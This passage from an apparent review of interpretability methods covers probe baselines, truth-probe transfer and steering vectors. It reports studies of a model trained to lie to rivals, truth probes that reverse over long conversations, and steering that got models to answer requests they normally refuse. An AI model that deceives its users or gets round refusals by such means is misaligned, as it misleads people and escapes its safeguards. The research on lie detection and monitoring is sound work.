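A randomly initialised model has the same architecture as the real one but untrained weights. Its hidden states still differ from text to text, because every token starts from its own random vector and the layers mix in the earlier tokens. A probe can therefore learn which words go with which label even though the model has learned nothing. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites earlier studies in which random encoders supported high accuracy. A small gap between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained models is a warning sign. If the AUROC is 0.90 on the trained model and 0.86 on the untrained one, training accounts for only 0.04. The comparison is more informative with few labels, since Hewitt and Liang cite evidence that small training sets separate trained from random representations more clearly. For unlearning, the analogous comparison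 is with a retain-only model.

It is cheaper to leave out the model altogether and fit a classifier on the words. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this for a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial word vectors | 54.5% |
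| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Best probe on hidden states | 63.6% |

The probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but 9 points above the word-count baseline. Only the 9-point gain is evidence that the model computes something about emotion beyond what can be predicted from single words.

How well a classifier can detect a concept from word counts alone depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.904, presumably because toxic text often contains insults. For sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model reached 0.97. Word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. The baseline should also be trained on as many labels as possible, since TF-IDF scored only 0.836 on toxicity with 500 labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features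 such as question length and the presence of a year to its text classifier. It then counts only the probe's margin over that classifier or the majority-class baseline, whichever is stronger. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that a probe given only the length of the answer scored 0.54, so length explains little of their result.

Garg calls the score available from simple inputs the floor and adds a ceiling, the best score anyone could reach from the full input. A probe's share of the distance between them is

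(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that he had trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where he could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after. The new data contained less information and the model extracted about the same share of it, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the representation broke down. Garg also compared published probes for geography, Othello boards, truth and user demographics with a text-only floor. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

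### Scores below chance

Testing a probe on new topics, templates and negations exposes its reliance on cues that happened to match the concept in the training set. For a truth probe, an AUROC near 0.5 on the new data suggests that the probe's direction has no relation to truth there. An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones, so it must be reading something related to truth.

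Negation can reverse a probe's predictions, as Marks and Tegmark's results for early layers suggested. A probe that reads only whether a city and country belong together gets plain sentences right and negated ones wrong. Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted on plain sentences were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, but scored about 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, probes fitted the same way worked on both. A researcher who tested only plain sentences would have had no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 5. Results also vary by model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that simple probes carried over to negated statements on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and on none for Llama-2-7B.

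*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case where an unwanted cue matches the truth on every example used to train the probe. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The expected answer to an ally is always the true bit, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be reading either. In conversations with rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit. There, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

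The second probe also had twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be reading a retained copy of it. Even with these caveats, a score below chance doesn't show that the information is missing.

The same study shows that refitting a probe can make a change in the fit look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on allies under each one. These probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, trained under another prompt and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same 14. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, though both were perfect on allies. Comparisons of prompts or checkpoints that use refitted probes should therefore also report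 results from a frozen one.

### How far truth probes carry over

Recent studies disagree about whether a probe fitted on one kind of truth works on others, partly because they test different things. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four. They failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against expectations. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so there is a single direction that covers all these cases.

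*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks had low similarity and didn't transfer, and that mixtures of probes didn't reliably help. Low similarity alone is weak evidence that probes read different things, because two probes can point in very different directions and still rank every statement alike if they differ only where the hidden states barely vary. In the data of Ying and colleagues, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. When they weighted the cosine between two probes by how much the hidden states vary in each direction, it explained 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The failed transfer is stronger evidence, but it may have occurred because the study tested whether probes could judge the correctness of the model's own answers, whereas most successes in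 other studies involved statements that researchers supplied.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe transfers better to a new subject than to a harder version of the same task. At layer 25, a probe fitted on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities. But a probe fitted on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted directly on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there. Adding the prompt "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities made the fitted direction almost perpendicular to the original. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe fitted on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements can perform poorly in a chat format, so the researchers made a version adapted to chat.

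In all these cases, the probe may have failed even though the model still separates true from false along another direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to rule this out by refitting the probe on each altered version of the text. They added typos, changed the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. On simple true/false statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like ordinary English. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell even for questions the model answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge depends on surface form. That seems right for changes that preserve meaning, but heavy typos also remove information, and Garg's ceiling would then fall along with the score.

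### Drift over a conversation

The same probe's output can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with both possible answers, recorded the hidden state at "Yes" or "No", and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers.

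A prompt declaring "opposite day", followed by two wrong answers, reversed the first version of this probe. The probe might have been reading which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training set, still labelled by the facts. They then replayed two existing conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which it praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. For each set of questions, they subtracted the probe's score for each wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences to get a margin.

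The margin stayed positive and roughly stable for general science questions, but in both cases it became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, so the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

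A live version of the consciousness chat gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the conversation. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as it switched roles. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

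Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. The swings in the argument support this, since a change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message. But they tried only a few conversations and did not fit a probe on labelled questions asked within them. In Jayabahu's game, such a probe recovered the truth perfectly. The drift results show that a probe fitted on short prompts can't reliably monitor long conversations, but another direction might still separate true answers from false ones throughout.

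### Concepts that need more than one direction

No single direction can capture the circle of weekdays, which Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024. Suppose the hidden state for day k, counting Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, contains the two entries (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The best linear probe for k then gives:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
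| True k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Probe | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

When a model represents the days of the week as a circle, a linear probe trained to predict their order from Monday to Sunday has an R² of 0.66. Many researchers would accept that as a decent result, yet the probe puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. It gives each day a position along one line through the circle, so it can't represent the return from Sunday to Monday. A yes-or-no probe for Monday can pick out Monday, which lies furthest along its own direction, but it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score because they are equally far from Monday.

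Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Beliefs*) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched that distribution. As they varied the average from 300 to 700, the hidden states moved along a curved path. A probe that distinguished an average of 300 from one of 350 got worse the further along the path they applied it. Someone who fitted a probe at one end and tested it at the other could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the average there.

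Defenders of linear methods can reply that several directions together may recover a concept that a single direction cannot. Two probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the day of the week exactly. Sarfati and colleagues fitted a linear classifier with a separate direction for each of nine averages, and it identified the correct average 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at layer 15. The curve is therefore linearly readable if "linearly" allows for several directions.

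But each added direction brings thousands more weights, and with enough weights a classifier can separate almost any set of training examples. Held-out accuracy partly addresses this problem. The relationships between the directions are better evidence that they follow the model's own structure. Sarfati and colleagues could approximate the direction for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400, without refitting, which would not normally work if the probe had memorised nine unrelated categories.

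## Steering a model along a concept direction

A probe can pass every control even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Steering helps test whether the model uses it, because researchers change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Developers also use steering to control models, since it needs few examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Building the vector

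The simplest method, activation addition, uses one pair of prompts. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For example, one can subtract the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love" and add a multiple of the resulting vector while the model writes. But the two words differ in more than sentiment, and the vector contains all of those differences.

Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, so that differences unrelated to the concept tend to cancel. Braun describes the usual version, which starts from questions with two answer options, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher runs each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and records the hidden state at that letter. The vector is the average difference over n questions:

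s = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Averaging the activation differences across contrastive pairs gives the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋, so the same vector can serve as a probe. The answer showing the behaviour should be labelled "A" in some pairs and "B" in others, or the vector will also contain the difference between the two letters. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

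A third method, inference-time intervention, changes the outputs of only some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Kenneth Li and colleagues developed it in 2023 to make models more truthful. They fitted a truth probe to the output of every head, chose the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs while the model wrote its answer.

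### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Researchers often steer at a middle layer and add the vector at every token the model generates. This can fail when the aim is to produce a particular word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered prompts about London towards "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. With steering at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 had no effect. Steering at the middle layer did work in a small Llama model when the target was refusing a request, a general behaviour rather than a single word.

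The steering strength also has to be tuned, because steering that is too weak has no effect and steering that is too strong ruins the text. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

### Measuring the side effect

The usual measure of a side effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on unrelated text. If p is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and q its distribution under steering, the divergence is

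KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering moves two possible next words from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, it is about 0.23. Billa averaged it over 50 unrelated prompts and divided the gain in the target word's probability by it. For completing sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at the middle layer.

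The damage that researchers measure after steering depends on which unrelated text they use for testing. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models towards one task and tested them on 11. Performance hardly fell on general instructions but fell much more on some narrower tasks, so testing only general instructions would have missed most of the damage.

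An unmeasured side effect can make a vector look much better than it is. Suppose a model chooses the truthful answer to only 20% of two-option questions about popular misconceptions. A vector that damages the hidden states so badly that the model chooses at random will raise this to 50%. Judged only on these questions, the vector would seem to make the model more truthful. But accuracy would fall to 50% on ordinary two-option questions, which the model used to answer correctly.

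A random vector of the same length is too weak a control for testing whether a steering effect is specific to the vector's direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction that the later layers use, so it usually has little effect at a length where a mean-difference vector has a large one. A fairer control scales up the random vector until it changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does. For example, suppose a sentiment vector raises the share of favourable reviews from 30% to 70%, with a divergence of 0.5 on unrelated text, while a random vector of the same length raises it to only 31%, with a divergence of 0.01. If scaling up the random vector until its divergence is 0.5 raises the share to 55%, only 15 of the sentiment vector's 40 points are specific to its direction. Averaging over many random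 vectors makes the comparison less dependent on one that happens to have an unusual effect.

Hsu and colleagues ran a related control in which they searched for the strength of each direction separately, so that random directions wouldn't fail just because they were too short. Averaged over the 11 tasks, random directions scored between 23% and 36% on four models, while directions from a probe scored between 51% and 74%. This is good evidence that the direction matters. But they chose each strength for task success and did not match side effects across directions, so the gap may overstate or understate how much of the improvement is specific to the concept.

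### AxBench: detection against steering

Wu and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The detection task tested whether a method could recognise the concept in new passages, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The steering task tested whether a method could make the model include the concept in its answers to everyday instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. It therefore penalises damage to the steered answer, but it doesn't measure damage to unrelated text.

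| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three kinds | – | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. An automatic procedure then describes each direction in words. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one vector for both detection and steering from the labelled examples.

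Asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than adding a mean-difference vector, and the gap was wider in the larger model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075 and the mean difference scored 0.322. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only in the smaller model. For every method that adds a vector, scaling the vector up made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

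The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because the mean difference scored only 0.028 higher than a classifier that counts words. Also, most examples with the concept came from different models than those without it, so differences in writing style may have helped every method. Detection scores also predicted steering scores poorly. Choosing the autoencoder's direction with labelled examples raised its detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered its steering score, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The next section discusses this mismatch.

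Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor results to the automatic descriptions, which often capture specific words but miss broader ideas. The concepts came from the same descriptions, so the ranking may not hold for broad behaviours such as honesty or refusal. Hsu and colleagues found that steering had a clear advantage in one case. It got models to answer requests they normally refuse, while two kinds of fine-tuning on ten examples did not.

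### How often steering fails

A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun built a vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested each vector on 500 new questions, measuring how far it moved the model's preference towards the answer that shows the behaviour. The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50%, no better than chance, for the least reliable.

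To test whether poor training prompts explain why some behaviours are hard to steer, Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind also tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore probably comes more from how the model represents the behaviour than from how the researcher words the examples.

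### Predicting success from the geometry

Braun found that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is close to both. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average, (1, 0), is far from both and less than a third as long as either. In the real data, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Across the 36 datasets, steering success had a statistically significant rank correlation with the agreement between the differences, and also with the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

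Differences in steering strength could explain part of this. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours whose differences disagreed were also steered less strongly. Weaker steering would shrink the effect but wouldn't reverse it, so the link with questions where steering had the opposite effect is better evidence.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the idea to six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

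SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

Steerability here is the slope of the model's preference against the strength of the steering vector. It correlated with the ratio at 0.76 across datasets and layers, and at between 0.69 and 0.82 within single models. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer left the correlation at 0.74, although the rank correlation was only 0.56 after controlling for the dataset. In simulated data with a known concept direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. These results suggest that steering works when the examples are clean enough to recover the right direction.

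These results are all correlational, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge, and a third factor could cause both good separation and easy steering. In Braun's comparison of prompts, adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steered no better, which is evidence against a simple causal link. One likely reason is that every pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, which raises agreement whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing among behaviours, but rewriting the examples to improve it may not improve steering. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether easily steered models still wrote fluently.

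### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile predicts how well steering will work without using a steering vector. The profile is the share of prompts, at each layer, for which the logit lens ranks the correct next word first. Billa tested it on 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as odd or even, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase steering produced in the target word's probability.

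Part of that correlation comes from concepts the lens cannot read at all, which barely respond to steering. Among families where the share exceeded 10%, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.93 on three models but only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. This cutoff left few families to compare, with 13 for Qwen-7B and 14 for Llama-8B. The predictor also depends on the families having similar formats and numbers of answers. Across five families that differed in these respects, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

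The profile can also suggest which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest share achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of those five families. For the fifth, geography, it achieved 0.1%, because the share was highest at layer 25 but steering worked best at layer 22.

According to Billa, the profile works because steering adds a vector that the output matrix then turns into word scores. If the vector raises the score of "Paris", the model becomes more likely to write "Paris". But this means the predictor and the outcome are partly the same measurement. It is also unclear what the steering changes, since a vector added with only four layers left could make the model write "Paris" without changing anything it would infer about the city. The tests covered only single-token answers, so it is not yet known whether the profile can predict steering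 of something like honesty over a whole paragraph.

### Why one vector helps one input and not the next

These predictors rank behaviours and layers, but they don't explain why the same vector works on one question and fails on a similar one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep the idea that concepts are directions but drop the assumption that unrelated concepts are at right angles, because concepts can't all be at right angles to each other when there are more of them than dimensions.

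The axis of the cylinder is the line between an input's own hidden state and the hidden state that would make the model express the target concept fluently. Many concepts contribute to the difference between these two states, and each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the total difference lies along the axis.

In practice, a steering vector comes from other examples, so it never points exactly along a given input's axis. Gao and colleagues summarise the vector's remaining component in a plane perpendicular to that axis. The target concept appears at a low dose if this component promotes it, but only at a higher dose or not at all if the component promotes competing concepts. They call the favourable regions of the plane sensitive sectors. Each input has its own axis and mixture of concepts, so the same vector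 can fall into a sensitive sector for one input and an unfavourable one for another.

They argue that one can estimate the size of the sideways push but not predict whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. For example, if three concepts have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), a difference of (2, 0) could be one unit of each of the first two or two units of the third.

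The experiments used 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the vector raised the dose needed for the concept to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher doses, as the theory predicts. Inputs with similar axes did not respond at similar doses (correlation −0.034).

That null result is weaker evidence for the cylinder than it seems, because any account in which individual responses are noisy would also predict it. The dose experiment is more specific, but it doesn't test the sectors. To test the sectors, Gao and colleagues optimised a separate set of vectors for each of several inputs and found that pushing in some sideways directions consistently helped while others hurt. The method needs a target output for every input, so it can describe a failure afterwards but can't predict one beforehand. The finding is compatible with the earlier correlations,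 since a behaviour can be easy to steer on average while individual inputs remain unpredictable. However, Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separation did not consistently predict steering success even at the level of behaviours.

### Letting the strength depend on the input

One response to this variation is to keep the direction and change the dose. Hsu and colleagues replace the fixed strength with a weighted sum of the hidden state's own entries:

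h → h + (c·h + c₀)·d

The dose is the multiple of the steering direction d added to the hidden state h. It equals c·h + c₀, the output of a linear probe, and training on ten examples of the desired output sets c and c₀ at each layer. Suppose d = (1, 0), c = (−1, 0) and c₀ = 3. A hidden state whose first entry is 0 gets a dose of 3, and one whose first entry is 2 gets a dose of 1, so both first entries end at 3. A fixed dose of 3 would have overshot in the second case, raising the entry to 5.

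With mean-difference vectors, the new method raised average accuracy over the 11 tasks from 69.0% to 82.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 75.9% to 77.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain also varied by task. With vectors from a more elaborate probe, averaged over four models, success at making text more positive rose only from 86.0% to 87.5%, while accuracy on truthful question answering rose from 58.5% to 79.5%. A fixed push may be enough for sentiment because almost any text can be made more positive in the same way, whereas the truthful answer differs from question to question. The new method could also make one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative, which a single fixed push cannot do.

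Some of the improvement may come from learning a separate strength for each layer rather than from adjusting to the input, since the fixed-strength method used one strength for all layers. If Gao and colleagues are right, varying the strength can solve only part of the problem, because scaling a vector without reversing it doesn't change the direction of its perpendicular component.

When the dose is learned, successful steering is also weaker evidence that the direction represents the concept. With learned doses, random directions scored between 46% and 72% on average, and on Qwen2.5-7B a random direction with a learned dose (72.4%) beat the probe's direction with a fixed dose (65.1%). The learned weights determine when and how strongly to steer, and ten examples are apparently enough to make steering along even an arbitrary direction useful. A test of whether a direction represents a concept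 therefore needs a random control with the same learned dose.

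## Why the best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

AxBench's linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly. This is partly because a good probe gives little weight to entries of the hidden state that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the concept changes them, while a good steering vector has to make the concept's changes in those entries too.

### A two-dimensional example

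Suppose a hidden state has two entries and a concept raises both by 2 on average, so the mean difference is (2, 2). Whether or not the concept is present, the entries vary independently, with variance 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The second entry is much noisier, so a probe should rely mostly on the first. Fisher's formula divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (2, 2/9), or (0.99, 0.11) as a unit vector.

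If the entries follow normal distributions, the AUROC depends only on d′, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Fisher direction has a d′ of 2.11 and an AUROC of 0.93, the highest of any direction. The mean difference, used as a probe, has a d′ of 1.26 and an AUROC of 0.81.

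For steering, the order reverses. Adding one unit of the Fisher direction moves the hidden state only 0.78 units along the mean difference. The rest of the push raises the first entry and lowers the second, which the concept doesn't do. Adding a constant λ to both variances before dividing gives directions in between:

| Direction | Unit vector | AUROC | Movement along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
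| Fisher (λ = 0) | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| λ = 5 | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The last column measures steering only if the model responds to nothing but movement along the mean difference. If the later layers used only the first entry, the Fisher direction would steer better. Geometry explains why the two directions can differ, but finding out which one steers better requires an experiment.

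### Filters and patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the same problem in 2014 for brain recordings. They distinguished a filter, the weights that extract a signal from a recording, from a pattern, the way the recording changes when the signal is present. A filter can give a large weight to a sensor that carries no signal, to cancel noise that the sensor shares with a useful one. In the earlier example with truth and formality, the second entry of the Fisher weights, (1.1, −1), served this purpose. Steering along these weights would add 2.1 units of truth and remove one unit of formality.

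To turn a filter w into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance matrix of all the hidden states:

pattern = Cov(h)·w

In the two-dimensional example, with groups of equal size, this matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 10). Multiplying it by the Fisher weights, rescaled to (9, 1), gives (19, 19), which is parallel to the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the product is always parallel to the mean difference when there are two groups and the Fisher probe uses the true covariance.

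Trained probes behave almost the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights, the pattern and the mean difference for 150 probes. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, while the weights and the pattern had a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also depended more than the patterns did on which questions the researchers used for training. Across five versions of each probe, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. Sparse autoencoders learn both kinds of vector for every feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that the encoder detects features and the decoder generates the hidden state from them.

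Park and colleagues' causal inner product also converts probes into steering vectors, but it uses the model's output word vectors to do so. They replace the ordinary dot product xᵀy with xᵀMy and choose the matrix M so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Multiplying a concept's probe by M gives its steering vector. They estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output word vectors.

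In the "cat" and "happy" example from the first section, the concepts added (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the hidden state, but their probes were (1, −1) and (0, 1). The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns each probe into the matching steering vector. The two probes are at 135 degrees in ordinary geometry but at right angles under the inner product defined by M. If "cat" and "happy" vary independently with variance 1, M is also the covariance matrix of the hidden states, so Haufe's formula gives the same steering vectors. In a real model, the two methods may give different answers.

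### Fourteen directions at the same side effect

Earlier comparisons tested a probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested directions between them, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance within the groups. They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per entry, which is 5 in the two-dimensional example. For each concept they tried 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

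The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all instruction-tuned, and the main experiment used one layer slightly below the middle of each. The truthfulness test measured how far steering increased the log-probability of the right TruthfulQA answer relative to the best wrong one. The sentiment test used Yelp reviews and measured the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was". The comparison set each direction's strength to give the same average KL divergence on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

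Reading worked best near λ = τ, where held-out AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between λ = 10τ and 316τ, where the direction was much closer to the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference was almost useless as a probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it could still steer the model.

The two concepts differed in how badly a good probe steered. In the table, a value of 1 means the same steering effect as the mean difference. The "best λ" columns use a λ chosen on one half of the held-out data and tested on the other half.

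| | λ = τ | Best λ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, the direction at λ = τ steered truthfulness poorly, and no direction steered it clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better.

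Much of that advantage for sentiment seems to come from a mismatch between the text used to fit the directions and the text used for steering. The sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. This control also gave the probes less text to read, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the mismatch. For truthfulness, the control removed an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of Gemma's mean difference by about two thirds. The 1.87 in the table therefore mostly reflects a weaker mean difference.

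The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction was more consistent. It remained in all six cases with matched texts. Across ten depths in each model, directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The 60 results are far from independent because they use the same texts and neighbouring layers of three models, but they make it unlikely that the gap depends on one choice of layer.

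To check the explanation from the two-dimensional example, Sadeghi and Becker predicted each steering effect by assuming that only movement along the mean difference matters. At λ = τ, the direction's cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. But the predictions were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, so movement at right angles to the mean difference must sometimes help too.

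The study is good evidence against using a probe's weights for steering without testing them first. It is weaker evidence that the mean difference is the best choice, because the best direction changed with the layer and the text. The study measured probabilities, and a vector can raise the probability of the right answer without changing the model's answer.

### Steering towards "unknown"

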